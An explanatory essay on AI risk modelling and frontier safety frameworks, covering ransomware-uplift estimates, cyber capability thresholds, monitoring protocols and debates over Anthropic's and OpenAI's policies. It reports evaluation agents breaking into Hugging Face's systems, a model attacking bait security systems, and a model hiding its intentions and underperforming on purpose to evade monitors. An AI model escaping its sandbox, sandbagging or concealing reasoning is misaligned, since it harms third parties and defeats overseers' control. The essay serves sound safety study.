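If the test holds up, the developer should read the transcripts of the successful negotiations. If the volunteers succeeded by finding more damaging documents, which the risk model already allowed for, only a parameter was wrong. But suppose some volunteers also had the model write to 2,000 of the firm's customers for each break-in, and 5% of those customers would pay $10,000 to keep their records private. That would add $1 million per break-in, or $5 million a year at five break-ins a year. The risk model would need a new branch for this income, because the group collects it whether or not the firm pays, and changing the payment rate for firms can't account for it.

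Leaving that branch aside, the revised criterion has to cover two steps at once. With attempts and contact unchanged, the harm stays within the limit as long as

$$\text{entry rate} \times \text{payment rate} \le 0.06$$

| Entry rate | Highest payment rate within the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 |

The old criterion is the bottom row, where AI has no effect on payment.

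The next extortion trial needs new files and different negotiators. The developer fitted the correction to the trial that revealed the error, so that trial can't also be used to confirm that the correction works.

The developer should also run the extortion trial on models it released under the old criterion. If last spring's model gets firms to pay 70% of the time, the expected harm with that model is $35 million a year, and the model has been over the limit since its release. The developer can still add safeguards if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but not if people have downloaded the weights.

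### Findings that call for a revision

Not every surprise calls for a new risk model. These are the most common findings and the change each one suggests:

| Finding | Where the error probably lies | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach full marks | The test | Build a harder or newer one, and until then assume the step is no obstacle |
| A model succeeds by a route nobody listed | The structure | Add the path, and look for a test of something that the old and new paths share |
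| A step that used to stop attackers no longer does | A parameter, and then the criterion | Move the criterion to the steps that still stop them |
| A model acts outside its assigned task | The structure | Treat the model as an actor, and testing as a place where harm can start |
| Incidents or usage data contradict the prediction | Any of the three | Check how complete the reports are, then the number of attempts and the defences, then look for a missing path |

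Tests of separate skills can miss a bottleneck that has moved. UK AISI has a simulated network, or cyber range, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the run, it completes about 3% of runs. At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 99% it completes 72%. An improvement from 90% to 95% on each skill might look unremarkable in separate tests, but the model would complete the whole attack more than five times as often. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can often retry a failed step. A cyber range also records where each run stops. If one model's runs mostly end at step 12 and its successor's at step 25, the bottleneck has moved, and the evaluators know where to look next. Jackson and colleagues welcome UK AISI's ranges as a move towards open-ended tests that are closer to real attacks.

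### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and on 1 September it rated Astra Critical, the first model to reach that level. The Preparedness Framework defines the two levels like this:

| Level | What the model can do | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Strong security, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company |
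| Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI's account of how it reached the Critical rating includes two of the findings in the earlier table. The first was saturation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, where a model has seen test material in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra did much better on the new set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less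 output.

The second was an unforeseen route to success. During the replacement test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit, which an evaluator who recorded only passes and failures would have missed. The test was meant to measure how well a model exploits known flaws, but the Critical threshold is about unknown ones, so Astra's route was better evidence about the threshold than its score.

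OpenAI also relied on expert-led assessments, in which Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The threshold requires "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's post describes only these two. This gap is a minor problem here, because OpenAI was raising its own model's rating and waiting for more examples would have delayed the safeguards. It would be a serious problem if a company relied on the word "many" to keep a model below Critical.

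### The July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach.

If so, the incident exposes a trade-off. Evaluators remove safeguards, supply tools and allow many attempts because they want to see the most a model can do. These choices also make the evaluation more dangerous, because a model that is good at breaking into networks may be able to escape the one built to contain it.

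The risk model for this danger has no hostile user. A crude version is

$$\text{breaches a year} = \text{test runs} \times \text{share in which the model tries to get out} \times \text{chance that a try succeeds}$$

If a developer runs a model 50,000 times a year in tests, the model tries to escape in 1% of runs, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the developer should expect one escape every two years. If the next model is better at hacking and one attempt in 50 succeeds, the developer should expect ten a year, even though the new model is no more inclined to try. Hacking skill therefore belongs in two risk models, one for criminals using the model to break into a firm and one for the model escaping a test. The number of escapes could also vary more than these averages suggest, since many agents in one environment may find the same hole at once.

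OpenAI had foreseen part of this. Its 2025 framework warned that highly autonomous models might bypass the sandboxes (isolated environments) and monitoring that constrain them. But OpenAI treated this mainly as a threat to its ability to track other risks, and it tied the safeguards against misalignment at the High level to large-scale internal deployment, which does not include evaluations. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI had included the danger in its risk model but apparently misjudged where it would arise.

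OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. This works only if a model can't do serious damage in about an hour. That assumption needs regular checking, because Astra needs far less output than Sol to build an exploit, and later models may be faster still.

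In response to the incident, OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that the agents had been running. It placed bait in a simulated environment to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Sol's result is as useful as Astra's, because it shows that the test can detect the behaviour. But OpenAI's post gives percentages rather than the number of tests, and zero attempts in 20 tests would be much weaker evidence than zero in 300.

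Astra's result is also less reassuring because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating intentions in its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without getting caught. OpenAI has mostly seen this when Astra was instructed to do it, and other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol did. Still, a model that can hide its intentions could also pass a bait test, so the test needs support from methods that don't rely on the model's written reasoning.

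By September, OpenAI's safeguards for Astra covered both malicious use and harmful actions by the model that nobody had authorised. Its 30 November proposal for shared limits across the industry moved further beyond misuse. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI links this to its finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A threshold based on whether people can monitor a model has little to do with how much the model helps criminals.

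Besides the incident, OpenAI cites the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research as reasons for the shift, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company presented the changes as a broader tightening of standards. But the August changes to monitoring and isolation closely match the July failures, so the incident probably explains much of their form. The incident may also have affected other companies. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations.

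### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August, OpenAI announced it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023, though the current edition is from April 2025 and had already reorganised the categories.

OpenAI has since published several related documents, but apparently no successor to version 2. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, before the incident, is easy to mistake for a new edition. It explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any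 frontier reinforcement learning run. It added that the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a system in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release.

OpenAI has therefore revised its practice before its thresholds. This order makes sense after a breach, because a gap in monitoring must be closed immediately, while a definition can be revised later. But it leaves outsiders to piece together the current rules from blog posts. Version 2 still has no published Critical standard for safeguards, although Astra is a Critical model and already on the market.

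Outsiders may soon learn more about how well the new tests work. OpenAI has signed agreements with four independent evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Transluce, will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to see what they miss. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If he is right, OpenAI has far more evidence for revising its risk model than the public has seen.

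### Checking a risk model without a catastrophe

Risk management standards include monitoring and review alongside every stage. Ziosi and colleagues left this out of their survey of open problems to keep the survey manageable. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe discussed it, and considered validation and updating among the least developed parts of the field.

As with the epidemic forecast, the main obstacle is the lack of outcomes to check a catastrophe model against. Near misses could take their place, but records of them are poor. Smaller harms, such as those Google's Tracked Capability Levels cover, happen more often and might supply some outcomes to check. The workshop produced two partial checks but didn't solve the problem.

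The first looks at how the risk model behaves. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies one input at a time over its plausible range to see how much the result changes. In the ransomware example, raising the contact rate from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the expected harm from $8 million to $12 million, while raising the payment rate from 0.2 to 0.8 raises it from $10 million to $40 million, so the payment rate is the better input to test next. Participants also suggested Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a result. If different panels of experts lead to the same ranking of inputs, the risk model is at least internally coherent. If one panel's estimates rank entry first and another's rank payment first, the choice of what to test depends on which panel the modeller asked.

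These checks take little effort, but their results depend on the ranges people choose. The developer who expected a payment rate of 0.25 might have tried values from 0.15 to 0.3. The estimated harm would never have passed $15 million, so extortion would have seemed safe to ignore. A sensitivity analysis also can't reveal a branch that is missing from the risk model.

The second check, partial validation, tests one component of the risk model against an experiment. For example, a trial in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with and without an AI model can test the estimate for one step of an attack. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the trial's data with the risk model's estimate before adding the data to the risk model. Once the modeller has updated the estimate to fit the trial, the two will agree whether or not the original estimate was any good. Partial validation would have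 caught the error in the extortion step, but it wouldn't show that the list of steps was complete.

### Keeping a list of assumptions

The workshop found it more tractable to keep track of assumptions. The modeller lists what each number depends on, the evidence for it and how confident anyone should be, then watches for news that would undermine it. For the ransomware example, part of the list might look like this. The last column is an addition to what the workshop proposed, and the figures are invented:

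| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Reopen it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact succeeds in half of attempts | Firms' phishing drills | High | A new year of drills differs by more than 10 points |
| Twenty groups make five attempts each | Police and insurers' reports | Low | Usage logs suggest more than 30 groups |
| AI has little effect on payment | Expert judgement | Low | A trial finds a rise of more than 10 points |
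| Firms don't change their defences | None | Very low | A survey finds that night-time monitoring has become common |

A developer can use the list to direct testing as well as to record it. The third assumption had little evidence behind it and concerned a step that could break the limit on its own, so it should have been among the first tested. A developer in early 2026 could also have listed the assumption that cyber harm starts only after a model leaves the test environment. The developer would then have had to reopen the risk model if it found any agent outside its sandbox, even one that had done no damage.

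Jackson and colleagues report that participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but generally thought that new evidence should prompt revisions, not only a fixed schedule. Reasons to revise would include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result or the failure of a core assumption. A fixed yearly review would have been too slow when OpenAI's cyber rating went from High to Critical in seven months, and it would waste effort in a year when little changed.

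A fixed review date is still useful as a backstop. Event-based triggers work only if somebody notices the event, and some assumptions fail gradually. For example, defences might improve by a few points each quarter without any single change large enough to prompt a review.

Modellers can keep a risk model simple and replace it often, or they can build in the way attackers and defenders adapt to each other, which requires many more estimates. The first approach seems better while data are this scarce, but participants feared that risk modelling and evaluation both have too few resources to keep up with frequent revision.

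### Combining evaluations, incidents and usage data

A risk model can draw on experiments, historical records and expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues would like to combine all three, but they consider it an open problem how to do so in a principled way.

Evaluations are most useful for showing that a capability exists. Evaluators design most of them to be repeatable and comparable between models, so they test models under controlled conditions with few surprises. But a risk model requires an estimate of how often the capability would work against a defender who fights back. Experts usually supply this estimate from their own judgement, so heavy reliance on experts is partly a sign of weak evaluations.

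Incident reports describe real attacks but leave out much of what a modeller needs. They may record a break-in without specifying the tools used. The common databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Damage estimates vary widely between sources, and developers have reasons to publicise successes rather than failures.

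Even an accurate count may provide little evidence about whether a risk model is right. In the ransomware example, an average of one attack a year succeeds without AI. Suppose the risk model predicts that a new AI model will raise this to three, but only one occurs the next year. The chance of exactly one attack is 37% if nothing has changed and 15% if the prediction is right, so the evidence favours "no change" by about 2.5 to 1. If victims report only half of all attacks, the chance of exactly one reported attack is 30% if nothing has changed and 33% if the prediction is right. The same count is then almost no evidence either way, rather than moderate evidence against the prediction. A developer who treats a quiet year as a refutation is making an assumption about reporting, and that assumption belongs on the list.

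Usage data have a different bias. A developer can see in its logs what people try to do with its model months before anyone reports an attack. But the logs cover only that developer's users, and a filter that flags misuse will miss the people who disguise it best. A fall in flagged requests could mean that fewer criminals are trying, that they have become more careful, or that they have moved to another company's model. Only the first is a reason to lower the number of attempts in the risk model.

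The baseline also gets harder to measure as AI becomes part of ordinary work, because it will be difficult to find attacks that certainly didn't involve AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that trials with recruited participants, some of whom work without AI, may eventually be the only way to estimate uplift. Those trials could exaggerate the uplift, because people who have used AI for years may be unusually bad at working without it.

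Modellers also risk counting the same evidence more than once. Experts base their estimates on the published benchmarks and incidents, so a modeller who averages the experts' figure with the benchmark and the incident count may be using one fact three times. The simplest precaution is to ask each expert which evidence they relied on. It also helps to compare the three kinds of estimate before combining them, because a disagreement between them is often the first sign that an assumption is wrong.

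Much of the missing evidence is in companies' private records. Workshop participants wanted an AI counterpart to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because airlines were reluctant to give safety data directly to their regulator. The new body would be independent of government and industry. If it had existed before July, and a company had reported an agent that probed the limits of its sandbox, other developers could have checked their test environments before one of their agents reached a real company.

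## Deciding how far a pre-set result should bind

When an evaluation shows that a criterion is on the wrong step, the developer should change it. But a company that wanted to release a model that had just crossed a threshold would also change the criterion, and outsiders may not be able to tell the two cases apart.

People disagree about how much freedom to leave the developer. Some want the deciding result fixed in advance. Others want the developer to argue each case in writing after seeing the evidence. A third group would let the developer revise a pre-set result, provided it declares its assumptions, records its reasons and lets outsiders check them.

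A company can promise which result will count as crossing the threshold, and it can separately promise what it will do then. It can bind itself tightly to one promise and loosely to the other, but much of the argument about Anthropic's policy treats them as a single promise.

### Fixing the result beforehand

The basic case for setting results in advance is that people weigh evidence differently once they know what they would lose by accepting it. Just before a release, staff have spent months on the model and a rival may be about to launch. Every test has flaws, so staff can always find a respectable reason to discount a bad result.

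Nobody has to lie for this to go wrong. Suppose a model really is over the line, and there are five defensible ways to analyse the test, each with a 20% chance of putting the model under the line by luck. If the developer picked one analysis beforehand, the chance of a false all-clear is 20%. If it can choose after seeing all five, the chance that at least one gives the all-clear is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

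Five analyses of the same data would overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company weakens it. One of their examples is xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

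SaferAI's researchers would also set the consequence in advance. They want thresholds in pairs, so that if a measure of risk reaches one value, a measure of the safeguards has to reach another (for instance, fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the model's refusals succeed). If the developer can't meet the second value, it would have to pause.

Anthropic has moved furthest away from binding commitments, but its experience provides some evidence that they work. The company says its early policy forced it to build better classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, because it needed them to comply with its own ASL-3 standard.

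The obvious objection is that a company would be bound by a badly chosen threshold too. In Anthropic's trial of weapons planning with Opus 4, the threshold for significant added risk was a fivefold uplift. Even a perfect score would have fallen short of that, so a company bound by this threshold alone would have had to clear any model.

A fixed result still leaves a lot of discretion to whoever chooses the tasks and decides how hard to try to elicit the capability, so it constrains a company only if somebody also checks the test. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the 2023 policy, it found that it had replaced the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy, that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that the evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy described. Anthropic judged that none of this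 posed more than minimal risk and that the replacement tasks were better, and it may well be right.

A binding threshold can also give a developer a reason not to find out whether a model has crossed it. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one justification for Anthropic's later change was that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a crossing, since that would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants both promises to be strict, because the more burdensome the consequences of a crossing, the more pressure there is on the people who decide whether one has happened.

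### Arguing each case in writing

The alternative is to test the model first, gather all the relevant evidence, and then write an argument that the model is safe enough. The argument can use evidence that no criterion covered, such as the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found during a test on known ones.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and its industry recommendations now ask developers for a strong argument instead. When Anthropic dropped pre-specified evaluations in October 2024, it also dropped a fixed safety buffer, saying that the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise one.

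Anthropic admits the drawback that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. No third party has that power over the whole industry, so for now Anthropic mostly judges its own arguments.

#### What changed in February 2026

The 2024 change loosened how evaluation results were interpreted, while Version 3.0, in February 2026, mainly loosened what Anthropic had to do in response to them. Version 3.0 dropped the previous version's description of the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It also separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and moved the most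 demanding safeguards into the recommendations.

The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A single company may also be unable to implement some of the safeguards. A RAND report described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

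Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might if other developers weren't making similar commitments. The earlier wording partly supports him. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", while the 2024 version let it consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

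Under the collective action argument, a rival's recklessness might justify releasing a model that has crossed a threshold, but it has no bearing on whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic has to rely on its other argument, that tests become outdated quickly and give ambiguous results, to justify not deciding in advance how it will interpret them. That argument is good for a threshold several years away, but it's weaker for a test the company will run next month, for which it could at least write down which scores would change its mind.

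Some threshold results still have binding consequences. If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying if it loses its lead. The dispute over METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is therefore also about whether this promise could apply.

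#### What the critics say

The most strongly felt objection is about trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how far Anthropic broke promises, and whether it benefited from people acting on them. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it, but they are still fairly positive overall. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

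Their more lasting concern is that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outside review is required only for a significantly redacted report on a model past the AI research threshold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has also been able to request one, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

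In SaferAI's reply, Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. But they argue that if a company defers the details until a capability appears, outsiders can't assess beforehand whether its plan is adequate, or afterwards whether it kept its commitments. They credit Anthropic for explaining version 3.0 at length, which other companies hadn't done when they weakened their own policies.

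The hardest case for Anthropic is probably its old threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. It also dropped the commitment to produce an affirmative case that the risks were under control once a model crossed the old threshold.

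Anthropic was hardly avoiding the work of risk reporting when it removed the threshold. It published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold, and it now publishes risk reports every three to six months. But a cynic would say that it removed the threshold just before it had to admit that a model had crossed it. Anthropic never told outsiders how the next model would have fared under the old threshold, though it could have done so in a paragraph.

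### Declaring the assumptions

The third approach starts from the observation that a test result means something only if several other things are true. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make developers publish those things, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. They list three assumptions behind a claim about an existing model and seven behind a forecast about future ones:

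| Assumption | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| The risk models cover every relevant route to harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for AI acting on its own, which may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task would fail the real one | Potentially for misuse; unclear for AI acting on its own |
| Evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Perhaps for misuse, if they have better access than attackers; unclear for AI acting on its own |
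| **Future models** | |
| The risk models cover routes open to the next generation | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for AI acting on its own |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities | The same difficulties as for existing models |
| The dangerous capability can't appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Evaluators drew out the precursors fully | The same difficulties as for existing models |
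| The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough to catch | No, since nobody can predict its size or whether it exists |
| Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models better | Feasible, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | Not without a track record, which doesn't exist yet |

In the ransomware example, a developer that found no uplift in entry would have to declare, among other things, that novices who failed to reach the backup server in five days would also have failed in five weeks. An outside expert on criminal groups could confirm or reject that claim, but might not think to check it if given only the criterion.

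Barnett and Thiergart would halt development, rather than just revise a threshold, if the justifications for an evaluation's assumptions were inadequate, and they believe that many of these assumptions can't be justified now. A regulator that applied their rule literally today would have to stop most frontier development that relies on evaluations for its safety case. Some people would welcome that, but it makes the proposal a poor fit for a company that wants a workable policy. A milder rule would treat a result as inconclusive whenever one of its main assumptions is unsupported, and apply precautionary safeguards until someone supports it.

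Declaring the assumptions behind a result also helps people know when to stop relying on it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when a key condition fails. If a developer cleared a model on the assumption that criminals had no good software for running it as an agent, the clearance would end the day such software came out, whether or not a review was due.

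Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors define their own metrics and criteria, instead of just confirming that a model passed the company's. This addresses the worry that a company will set itself an easy threshold, but an auditor who wants to be hired again may also have an incentive to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, requiring cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, and looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. The deepest audits they describe, in which the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, aren't yet feasible.

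### How specific the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues measured how much twelve companies commit to in their frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with scores ranging from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. One or two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them. A phrase like "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

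| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring provision for every criterion.

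Criteria for deciding when a threshold has been crossed fall under analysis and evaluation, where even combining the companies' best practices yields a score of only 39%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. OpenAI stood out for including a fivefold speed-up in its self-improvement threshold. No company scored above 50% for having a clear policy to halt development if safeguards fall short, or for showing that its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below a stated limit.

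Anthropic's narrow lead comes from governance. Without that category, OpenAI would be about three points ahead. The scores cover version 2.2, so even before version 3.0, Anthropic's framework was better at specifying who makes decisions than which evaluation results should determine them. Version 3.0 would presumably lose marks for dropping the pause commitment.

The researchers also examined revisions to Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example for its machine learning research threshold. Version 3.0 only required substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also merged two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one less precise definition. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies made them because they had learned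 something or to give themselves more discretion.

These ratings are useful for finding gaps but much less useful for ranking companies by safety. They measure whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company could earn good marks for a precise threshold set far too high, or for commitments it doesn't keep. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

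### What the law adds

Two sets of rules now refer to these frameworks, and neither demands a numeric result.

The European Union's AI Act puts obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which, as Stelling and colleagues explain, obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its risk management criteria. The Code calls for developers to model each systemic risk and define risk tiers that are "measurable". A tier can be measurable without being a number. One that a model reaches when an expert panel watches it complete every step of a simulated attack would plausibly qualify, while one defined as "significant help", with no stated way to determine whether a model provides it, plausibly would not.

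California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess their capability thresholds. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, but the law holds them to what they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it's legally unclear what would count as a violation.

This arrangement rewards vagueness unless regulators also require a minimum level of precision, because a company can almost never be caught breaking its word if it writes "meaningful uplift" instead of "at least 10 more attempts in every 100." Companies can also put their legal commitments in a different document from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, so an outsider who finds a broken promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy would need to check whether the legal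 document contains it too.

Reporting standards could help with what the law leaves open. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about evaluations, beginning with chemical and biological ones. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results informed its decisions. Such disclosure is far more informative when the developer set a threshold before the test, because without one it can describe a score in full detail and still decide afterwards what the score meant.

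### A procedure for changing a criterion

None of the three approaches is enough alone. A sensible combination is to fix the reading of each test shortly before running it, keep the consequence proportionate so that there is less reason to fudge the reading, and allow changes through a procedure that makes convenient ones difficult. Anthropic's policy already has part of such a procedure:

| | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | A stricter procedure |
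|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anyone who works on the evaluations or the risk model, in writing, with the evidence |
| Who approves | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | For a stricter line, the head of evaluations; for a looser one, the board, after an outside reviewer has reported |
| What the company publishes | The new text by the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences | The same, plus the reasons, the evidence, the reviewer's opinion and any models whose status would change |
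| Whether it still reports the old criterion | Not addressed | Yes, for at least the next two models |
| Whether the change applies to a model already tested | Not addressed | Yes if the new line is stricter; no if it is looser |

The left column has two gaps besides those marked "not addressed". First, the two people who propose a change also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Second, the procedure covers only the text of the policy, which no longer contains the test results that determine whether a risk is acceptable. If Anthropic raised the acceptable uplift in a trial from 2.8 to 3.5, the policy's wording wouldn't change, so the board wouldn't have to approve it. A procedure for changing criteria has to cover the thresholds printed in system cards, because those are the actual criteria.

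The last row of the table matters most. Suppose the ransomware developer applies stronger safeguards if novices with the model succeed in at least 10 more attempts out of every 100. The new model scores 12. An engineer then discovers that the monitoring system was switched off in half of the simulated networks, which made them too easy to attack. The developer should treat the result as inconclusive, keep the stronger safeguards, and rerun the trial on the repaired networks with the threshold still at 10, rather than raise the threshold to 15 and clear the model. If the model is below the threshold, the repaired test will probably show it, and the developer will have lost a few weeks.

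If new police figures show that there are fewer criminal groups than a developer thought, it has a good reason to raise the line itself, and the looser line can apply from the next model onwards. As with a reworded threshold, the developer should report that model's result under both lines, so that readers know to check the police figures more closely if the model is below only the looser one.

A company could fairly object that this makes thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen, so they may become too cautious over time. It might also respond by setting loose thresholds from the start. Excessive caution does limited harm when new models arrive every few months, since a mistaken threshold affects only one or two of them. Loose initial thresholds are harder to prevent from inside a company, which is the best argument for having an outsider review the original criterion as well as the changes.

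### Questions to put to a system card

Most outsiders first see a crossing criterion in a system card, next to the result it is supposed to apply to. They can answer these questions from a good card, and a missing answer is also informative.

1. Which result would have counted as crossing the threshold, and is there a dated version of that line from before the test?
2. Could any model have reached the line? Check it against the control group's score and the maximum possible score.
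3. Does "did not cross" mean that the developer ruled the capability out, or only that it failed to rule it in?
4. Which tests in the previous model's card are missing from this one, and does the developer explain why?
5. Would the model have crossed under the previous wording of the threshold?
6. Which assumption would overturn the conclusion if it were false, and has anyone outside the company examined it?
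7. How hard did the evaluators try to draw out the model's abilities, compared with the people in the risk model?
8. Who made the final decision, were they also responsible for the release date, and could anyone have overruled them?
9. Could the outside testers publish what they liked? None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI assessed promised this, although Anthropic's newer policy promises it to reviewers of its risk reports, apart from confidential information.
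10. What event would make the developer withdraw the conclusion before the next model comes out?
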